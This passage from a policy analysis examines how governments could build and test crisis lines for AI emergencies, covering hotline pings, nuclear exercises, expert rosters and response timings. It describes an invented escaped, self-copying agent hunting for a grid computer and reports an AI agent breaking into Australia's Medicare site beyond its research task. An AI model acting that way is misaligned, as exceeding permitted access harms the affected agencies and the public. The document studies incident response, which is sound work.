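When a contact fails to answer, the office writes to that state's UN mission to ask for any updates. It is sensible to treat a failed test as a reason to correct the list. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that only a few secretariats that run such directories send pings, so there is little to compare the response rates with.

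In March 2025 the UN held its first drill for the contacts. Each participant was to join one of four three-hour online sessions in English and play either a diplomatic or a technical role, exchanging information with the others about a fictional incident. The drill could show whether people knew what to ask each other, but not whether they would answer a call at night, since they had registered weeks before.

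Dominioni (2026) reports in *Confidence-building measures* that early proposals for pings and simulations won little support, but did better once delegates presented them as ways to make the directory work. In July 2025 states agreed to hold both regularly. American and Chinese negotiators could take the same approach, because it is easier to agree to maintenance than to inspections of each other's night staff.

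More than 120 countries had named contacts by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). At a July 2026 session, Argentina said that periodic pings would not be enough because states also need the confidence to use the directory when it matters, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Vanuatu added that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens" when someone uses a channel. A ping cannot provide that certainty because nothing happens after the reply.

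### Nuclear emergency exercises

The IAEA runs exercises at three levels, each involving more of the response than the last. ConvEx-1 checks whether national contact points receive messages and answer them. ConvEx-2 rehearses particular tasks, such as filling in the reporting forms. The agency holds ConvEx-3, a full-scale exercise, every three to five years.

The latest ConvEx-3 took place on 24 and 25 June 2025 and simulated a severe accident at the Cernavodă nuclear power plant in Romania. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). An exercise of that length is useful because it tests handovers between shifts, which a three-hour simulation would not. An office that works eight-hour shifts has to hand the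 emergency over at least four times in 36 hours.

Romania had already played the country where the accident happened in a ConvEx-2 exercise in October 2023, with 62 countries and international organisations, according to Counter-IED Report's *IAEA*. Starting with a smaller exercise would also suit an AI line, because governments might not hold a second joint exercise if the first involved ministers and went badly.

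An AI exercise could copy the role of the OECD's nuclear agency, the NEA. The NEA's task was to survey the protective decisions of governments outside the country where the accident happened, and afterwards it worked with the other organisations to identify gaps. In the invented case, the second copy of the agent is running in state C, which neither sent nor received the first message, so somebody in the exercise should have to find out what state C is doing.

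A Chinese national centre for nuclear medical emergencies also took part, answering questions on treatment and public health, according to China CDC's *"ConvEx-3 (2025)" International Nuclear Emergency Communication Exercise Successfully Concluded*. So Beijing allows technical staff to answer foreigners in an emergency exercise, at least when an international agency runs it and the simulated accident is outside China, in this case in Romania.

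The IAEA's timetable for full-scale exercises would not suit AI. The agency held its earlier ones in 2005, 2008, 2013, 2017 and 2021. Reactors change little in four years, but an AI exercise designed in 2021 would not have included agents that could break into a power grid.

### The weekly call between India and Pakistan

The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a direct line between their directors general of military operations since 1971. Since the early 1990s, officers at the two headquarters have spoken on it every Tuesday. The callers are usually more junior than the directors general and often have little to report.

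The best recent evidence of how useful such a habit is comes from 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The armies still spoke the following Tuesday, when the Indian side complained about firing across the line that divides Kashmir. The call did not prevent the fighting that began on 7 May, but on 10 May the two directors general agreed over the hotline to stop.

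Decades of weekly calls did not prevent a fault on the line between the Indian and Pakistani generals in the middle of a battle. By the Indian foreign ministry's account, Pakistan asked for the call at 12:37 but had technical trouble connecting, and the two generals spoke at 15:35. The ministry also mentioned the Indian general's availability, so the fault may explain only part of the wait. The formula T/2 assumes that breaks come at random, but a crisis may make them more likely, through damage, overload or a cyberattack. An AI line is especially exposed because the incident that makes a call necessary could also disrupt the network that carries it.

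A separate line between the two foreign ministries has done worse, and Miller notes that it has been described as moribund. The weekly routine may explain the difference, though armies facing each other across a disputed border also have more to discuss.

### Exercises for AI emergencies

The better-known AI exercises test judgement more than communications. In 2024 CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other agencies. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident. CISA used the results in a playbook, published in January 2025, which has checklists for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. The checklists are probably the most useful product for a crisis line, since they cover much of what a duty officer needs to learn from a company.

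RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, they had to respond to cyberattacks on American infrastructure without knowing at first that AI agents nobody controlled were responsible. The response they favoured depended heavily on whom they blamed. State B's officials would likewise not know whom to blame until state A told them who, if anyone, controlled the agent.

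The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. These exercises are a good way to explore how a race between two countries might go, but a government can learn very little about its crisis line from them, because the players usually sit in one room. The player acting as the American president can talk directly to the player acting for Beijing, who is often another American.

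In a test of the line, people would stay in their usual offices in the two capitals, and each would have only the information they would have in a real incident. The company's engineers would have the agent's logs, and the grid operator would have the list of affected machines. Organisers would start with state B's question at 02:03 and record when each fact reached the person who needed it. If the governments are not ready to do this together, the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua could try it first, with former officials at the desks and Chinese participants at the Chinese end.

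### Does routine use build a habit of answering?

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Karson and Koh propose keeping the AI line "operationally warm" through regular exchanges outside emergencies.

Staff would benefit from regular test calls because real alerts would be too rare to keep them in practice. With a daily test call and a six-person rota, each officer would handle about sixty calls a year and would stop being nervous about using the telephone.

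The claim about governments, that routine use makes answering the default, is less certain. If a line rings once in two years, a call can go unanswered without anyone deciding to ignore it, because the officer can wait for instructions that nobody sends, but if it rings every day, somebody has to order her to stop answering and may have to justify the order. The Tuesday calls fit this account, and so does Russia's NRRC, which kept sending launch notices after the break over New START. But the cause may run the other way, because governments that want to keep talking are also the ones that keep up their routine calls.

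One objection to a daily call is that it gives a government something to cancel. Miller writes that the two Koreas use their line every day for ordinary business, except when tension interrupts it. North Korea stopped answering in April 2023. In February 2023 Ely Ratner, a US assistant secretary of defense, accused China of opening and shutting lines to show pleasure or displeasure, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). According to War on the Rocks, China generally suspends routine military contacts during a crisis and negotiates about them again afterwards.

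Tests cannot prevent this and may even invite it, but they do give early warning. South Korea knew within hours that the North had stopped answering. If Beijing stopped taking daily calls, Washington would have until the next emergency to find another route, perhaps through an embassy or the trade negotiators. With monthly calls, it might not find out until the emergency. The two governments could also make the tests less tempting to cancel by having software check the link and keeping all the results confidential. A leader would then gain nothing with the public by stopping a test it had never heard of, though stopping it could still send a signal to Washington.

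The other objection is that people who answer test calls may not answer in a crisis, and evidence from Beijing supports this. David Sedney, a former US official who negotiated the current military hotline, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up American test calls and thanked Americans who rang with holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff said they would check with their leaders, and then "Nothing would happen."

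That line would have passed every link check and every unannounced call. A year of successful daily calls would have put its failure rate below 0.8 per cent for test calls, but would have given almost no evidence of how it would work after a collision or a bombing. The staff seem to have had the habit of answering, but they did not have permission to say anything, and more practice calls would not have given them that permission.

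The objection holds for unannounced calls. It is weaker for drills, because the caller can request something specific. If the caller asks whether the grid operator has disconnected the maintenance computer, an officer without a mandate has to find somebody who has one, and both sides can see how long that takes. If the reply is always "we'll check", they learn before a crisis that the mandate is missing. A line that fails a drill in calm conditions will almost certainly fail in a crisis. Passing shows only that the line might work, because a drill cannot reproduce the anger after an embassy bombing.

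Calls about small but real matters resemble a crisis call more closely than any test does. Miller cites press reports that the American and Russian air operations centres used their Syria line as often as ten or twelve times a day, and those calls concerned actual aircraft. On an AI line, each government might give notice of a planned security test that could send unusual network traffic abroad, or ask about a suspected minor intrusion that turns out to be a false alarm. The officers would then practise getting statements cleared when someone in their government has a mild objection to disclosing the information.

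A reasonable schedule for a US–China line might be an automatic link check every hour, a randomly timed call every day, a drill every quarter and an exercise every year. If money or patience runs short, cutting some of the daily calls would be better than cutting the drills.

### Keeping a drill from looking real

The more realistic a drill is, the more likely someone is to mistake it for a real emergency. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill". An officer sent a missile warning to phones across the state, and later said he had believed the emergency was real. The agency had not prepared a correction and took 38 minutes to send one.

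Between two governments, such a mistake could be worse than the incident they were rehearsing. Drill messages should have their own format number, and the word "drill" should appear in every field, so that it still appears if somebody copies a single line into an email. The drill should involve only people who have agreed to take part, or a grid engineer might disconnect a real computer. Both sides also need a fixed phrase for a genuine emergency that begins during a drill, like the "no duff" that British soldiers use on the radio, and the printed list should include its Chinese equivalent. The authentication code has to cover the drill label, or a forger could make the other side ignore a genuine warning by adding the word "drill" to it.

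## Bringing in technical experts at speed

Expert call-out is the procedure a duty officer uses to bring on-call experts into the response. It covers whom she calls, how long she waits before trying someone else, and what she may tell the person who answers. In a drill between Washington and Beijing, this step would probably be the first to go wrong, because a message about an escaped AI agent could arrive at 2 a.m., when most of the people on her list are asleep.

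On-call experts, who sleep or do their ordinary jobs until the phone rings, cost less than an expert on every shift and can cover more subjects. An expert in the duty room can start within a minute, but one whose field is AI agents may understand little more than the duty officer about a stolen model or a chatbot that helped somebody grow a pathogen.

### What has to exist before the phone rings

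A roster sorted by job title is not much use to an officer who doesn't know what kind of expert she needs. She would do better with one sorted by question:

| What she needs to know | Who can probably answer |
|---|---|
| Can the agent copy itself or hide? | A tester from the national AI institute who knows that company's models |
| Could it cut off the power? | An engineer who works on grid control systems |
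| What could a thief do with these weights? | A specialist in model security |
| Would the chatbot's instructions for a pathogen work? | A biologist with a security clearance |
| Is this claimed break in a cipher real? | A mathematician from the national cyber agency |

Each row needs several names. Suppose that any one expert answers a night call 60 per cent of the time. If the officer rings three at once, the chance that at least one picks up is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If she rings them in turn and gives each ten minutes, she has the same chance but may need half an hour. (The sum assumes that the three behave independently, which they won't if they have all gone to the same conference.)

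A firm promise to answer requires many people. If each expert is on call one week in six, each row needs six people, so five rows would need 30, more than a small institute can spare. One AI generalist could instead formally promise to answer within, say, 15 minutes, while the specialists only agree that the officer may wake them.

There should be two response times, one for answering the phone and another for reaching a place where the expert can read a secret document. Security clearances take months, so the government has to arrange them in advance. It also has to give the expert a secure telephone at home or accept that he will drive to an office. An expert with neither a clearance nor a secure telephone can still help if the officer has prepared a version of the question that is safe to share. For example, the officer could ask, "An agent has copied passwords from an office network and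 is looking for a maintenance computer. How would you stop it?" This reveals almost nothing, and a good answer could be more useful than a secret briefing an hour later.

Testers may also need the company's permission before they share its data. Each company could sign an agreement in advance listing what the government may share abroad in an emergency, such as the network addresses an agent has used and whether it can copy itself. Chatham House, a London think tank, wants governments to have emergency powers to request data rapidly on reasonable grounds. Al-Sayed goes further, arguing that a US–China centre modelled on the NRRC would be pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. That seems too strong for the first hour, when a company with an agent loose in a power grid has good reason to want help. The argument is more convincing for the hours that follow, when the company's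 lawyers may object to sharing data.

Both governments also need a rule on whether their experts may speak to each other directly. Without that rule, a cautious expert will refuse to talk, and one who wants to help may say too much.

### Ninety minutes or fifty-five

In the invented case, authentication might take 5 minutes, translation 10, the duty officer's first assessment 10, reaching an expert 15, getting facts from the company's engineers 30, and approval of a reply 20. An officer who does these steps one at a time would need 90 minutes. If she called both the expert and the company as soon as she had authenticated the message, she would need 55.

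| Step | Minutes | Finished at minute, one step at a time | Finished at minute, with both calls at minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Translation | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| First assessment | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Reaching an expert | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Facts from the company | 30 | 70 | 35 |
| Approval of the reply | 20 | 90 | 55 |

State B's question arrived at 02:03, and state A promised to write again at 03:00. On the faster schedule, the full reply is ready at 02:58. On the slower one, it is ready at 03:33, so the officer has to send a nearly empty update at 03:00.

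The second schedule comes from a short sum, in which only the longest of the overlapping tasks counts:

5 + max(10 + 10, 15, 30) + 20 = 55

The reply waits longest for the company's engineers, who take 30 minutes. Translation and assessment finish ten minutes before the engineers do, and the expert is on the phone fifteen minutes before, so a faster translator or an expert who answered at once would save no time. If the engineers took 20 minutes, the reply would go out ten minutes sooner. Cutting their time further would not help, because the reply would still have to wait for translation and assessment.

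No other step runs during approval, so each minute saved there shortens the total by a minute. The officer could wake the senior official at minute 5 as well and let him follow the facts as they arrive. If he then needed only five minutes to approve the text, the total would fall to 40 minutes.

The faster schedule depends on two assumptions that could fail. The first is that the officer knows which company to ring at minute 5, before the message has been translated. A form with the company's name in a fixed place would solve this, as long as state B knows the name. If she has to wait for the translation, the engineers start at minute 15 and the reply takes 65 minutes. The second is that the engineers can collect the right facts without the expert's questions. If they can't start until he joins them at minute 20, the reply takes 70 minutes. They would probably begin with what they know and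 let him interrupt.

Calling people before the first assessment will also wake some of them unnecessarily, but with a few alerts a year that is a minor burden.

The 30 minutes for the company is the most doubtful number in the table, because in the invented case the engineers already know that their agent has escaped and are looking at its logs. A company that first hears of the problem from the duty officer might take far longer.

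### Who told Australia, and when

OpenAI took weeks to discover that its model had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, operates the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the Medicare site and got in between four and five in the morning on 19 June. (It was still 18 June in California, which is probably why press accounts give both dates.)

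| Date in eastern Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw that the agent used |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have all heard |

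OpenAI told Australia about the break-in 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI's own staff had recorded it. The timeline includes no warning from the US government, which may not have known or may have had nobody responsible for passing on the news.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, says Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI's email had offered to brief Services Australia's security staff and provide evidence, so if the blog is right, Services Australia took twelve days to reply. In the timed example, by contrast, the duty officer calls the company at minute 5.

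The agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre works around the clock, so people were awake when the email arrived, and analysts there stayed up on the night of 14 September to investigate the flaw. But OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Either the email arrived after that day's check or staff missed it. It sat there for almost 36 hours, and then the weekend began. Some caution was reasonable, because anyone can write to a public inbox and claim to be OpenAI, but staff could have verified the sender in minutes by phoning the company on a known number.

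A duty officer is most tempted to delay for the same reason OpenAI did. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He had since concluded that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also said a company should use all the right channels so that several parts of a government are told. In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it should have handled its response better.

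The company was using about 7,000 AI chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to help review some 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents. Reading one agent's logs is a different task, but the scale of the review suggests that a duty officer who asks "Has your agent been anywhere else?" should not expect a quick answer.

Calling in experts would not have helped during the first 54 days, when apparently nobody knew. It could have removed most of the nine-day delay between the email and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. The email mentioned "An OpenAI model", so an officer with a roster would have had good reason to call the AI Safety Institute on 11 September. Instead, the institute learned of it roughly a week later, when the politicians did.

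The delay seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read patients' records or kept a way back in. But anyone else could have found the flaw until Australian staff began repairs in mid-September, and Kwon agreed that they might never have discovered the break-in without the email. Australia is now considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents. The law would have to name an office to receive the reports, and companies should be able to reach it by telephone.

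### A weakness in the world's cryptography

In December, governments and companies handled a more delicate discovery more successfully, at least among allies. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public.

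Outsiders cannot check how prompt the companies were, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The public record starts on 2 December, when US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries but named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not say when, and it is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the result themselves or relied on the Americans' assessment.

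This exchange needed almost all the listed preconditions. The companies had somebody in government to tell, and the Americans had a secure way to tell the British. The NCSC employs people cleared to receive a secret about cryptography and trained to understand it. If the message had gone to a foreign ministry's night desk over an ordinary line, the officer could only have filed it. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement, and it is hard to see what an American expert could usefully have told a Chinese one. Defenders need to know what the weakness is, but naming it might help an attacker before anyone has replaced the affected systems.

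The public announcements went less smoothly. On 2 December, three US agencies said jointly that the discoveries presented no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries a significant threat in its own notice the same day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) says Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

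The two notices can both be true. A weakness may be serious for information that has to stay secret for decades and still be no reason to worry about a bank account this week. A specialist would probably see that at once, but a duty officer in a foreign capital reading both notices might reasonably think the American government disagreed with itself.

Outsiders had also begun to wonder whether the warning concerned a paper on newer, quantum-resistant cryptography that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Whitehouse said it did not, and that the two were "not in the same ballpark". The companies did not confirm this until 5 December. Whitehouse did not name an algorithm or a discoverer, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. An expert on call could follow his example by giving people the facts they need to act and leaving the rest to the government that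 holds the secret.

### Borrowing experts from other countries

A small country may have no one to fill half the roles on the roster. In the invented case, state C has a copy of the agent running on a rented server and may never have tested an advanced model. It would have to borrow an expert, as governments have done in other fields.

The most complete system for sharing experts is the nuclear one. In 1986, states adopted a convention on assistance after a nuclear accident alongside the one on notification. The IAEA now runs a Response and Assistance Network, in which some forty states have registered teams and equipment by speciality, such as measuring radiation, finding lost radioactive sources or treating burns. A state asks for what it needs, and the agency matches the request with an offer. Some experts travel to the affected state, while others stay at home and analyse data it sends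 them.

An AI agreement could copy several of the convention's clauses almost unchanged. The state that asked for help stays in charge on its own territory. Both sides must keep confidential information to themselves and use it only for the agreed assistance. A helper must also make every effort to coordinate with the affected state before telling the public about its work. The clause on speed is less suitable, since it obliges a state only to decide "promptly" whether it can help. A radiation team with a lorry full of instruments may need days to arrive, but an AI expert needs a laptop and a copy of the logs, so nearly all the help could be remote.

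Computer emergency response teams are much quicker and less formal. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program crippled part of the early internet. Hundreds of teams now belong to an international forum called FIRST, and their members often know each other well enough to send a message at night without asking a ministry. They label each message to show who may see it: red for the named recipients only, amber for people in their organisation who need it, green for the wider security community, and clear for anyone. State A's expert could use the same labels for an agent's network addresses, so that state B's engineers would know whether they may pass the addresses to a software company.

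Informal networks also find people whom no government has thought of. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a young security researcher in England, noticed an unregistered web address in the code and registered it for about ten dollars, which turned out to stop the program from spreading. A roster of government employees would not have included him, which is a good reason to include outsiders.

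Politics affects these networks, though. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls. Engineers at an AI company on a US trade blacklist could similarly be cut off from the colleagues they need.

The closest thing to one rival lending experts to another happened around the start of the year 2000. American and Russian officials feared that old computers would misread the date and produce false signs of a missile attack. From late December 1999 to mid-January 2000, about twenty Russian officers worked in shifts beside American ones at an air force base in Colorado. They watched American data on missile launches, and the Russians had a telephone line to their own command in Moscow. The date caused no false alarm, but American sensors detected real missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya, where it was at war. Officers in the room could see that these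 were short-range weapons and were not aimed at the United States.

Because the officers sat side by side, a Russian officer who doubted an explanation could look at the same screen as the Americans, which a telephone line would not allow. The Americans chose what the screen showed, so they could share warnings without revealing everything their satellites could do. American and Chinese experts could similarly watch an escaped agent's activity on a shared display that leaves out how the company built the agent.

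The temporary centre in Colorado worked partly because everyone knew the date years ahead. An AI agent could escape without notice, and nobody can keep twenty foreign experts in Colorado indefinitely. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but the plan stalled over taxes and liability and the centre never opened. The temporary centre was nearly lost too, because Russia broke off preparations for some months in 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

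Chatham House thinks rapid-response teams for AI are most feasible among allies and should be hosted by the international network of AI safety institutes, because those institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. Allied teams probably are the most feasible, and Britain or Australia could join one fairly soon, but they would not help with a call between Washington and Beijing.

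### Letting the experts talk to each other

Suppose state B's grid engineer wants to ask the company's engineer five questions. If each question goes through the duty officers, it takes perhaps two minutes to reach state B's officer, ten to be translated and two more to reach the company. The answer takes as long to come back, so each exchange lasts 28 minutes and all five take more than two hours. With both engineers and an interpreter on one call, they might finish in twenty minutes. State B could send all five questions at once, but the second often depends on the answer to the first.

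In the invented case, the company took half an hour to trace the address that was still sending commands to one of state B's machines. On a direct call, the grid engineer could have read out the address as soon as she saw it and mentioned that the commands were going to the maintenance computer, which might have saved the company ten minutes.

Chatham House also credits contacts between technical experts during WannaCry with getting round the constraints of national politics. This worries ministries, because an engineer under pressure, talking to another who clearly understands the problem, will explain things that no diplomat would have cleared. He may mention how the agent got past a defence, or guess that the company was careless, and by morning that guess could be in a foreign minister's briefing as the American position.

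The risk of disclosure depends heavily on the incident. To stop an escaped agent, the experts mostly need addresses, times and the names of affected machines. A rival could learn little from these about how to build a better model. If a model's weights are stolen, nearly every useful question is about what the model can do and how its owner protected it. Experts from the two sides should probably not talk directly about a stolen model, at least until both governments know who took it.

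Keeping the experts quiet doesn't prevent mixed messages either. The American agencies' two notices on 2 December caused confusion even though no engineers' calls to foreigners were involved, and a technical official in another country cleared up part of it. An expert who hears the other side misunderstand something can correct it in a sentence, whereas two ministries might take a day to notice the mistake.

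On balance, a supervised call seems worth allowing when an agent has escaped. The duty officers would open it once the first full notification had gone out, stay on the line, and end it if the talk moved to blame or to the model's design. The experts would keep to the list of facts that both governments had approved. Only the written messages would count as either government's position, so at the end the officers would send anything important in a numbered notification. Translating it would take a few minutes, but the grid operator can start disconnecting the maintenance computer in the meantime.

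The officers can't supervise a conversation they don't understand, and both may mistake a probing question for a harmless one. State A could ask its own on-call expert to listen while the company's engineer speaks. The expert would at least notice when the engineer was about to reveal more than the question required, and could tell the duty officer when the other side had moved from questions about the power grid to questions about the model.
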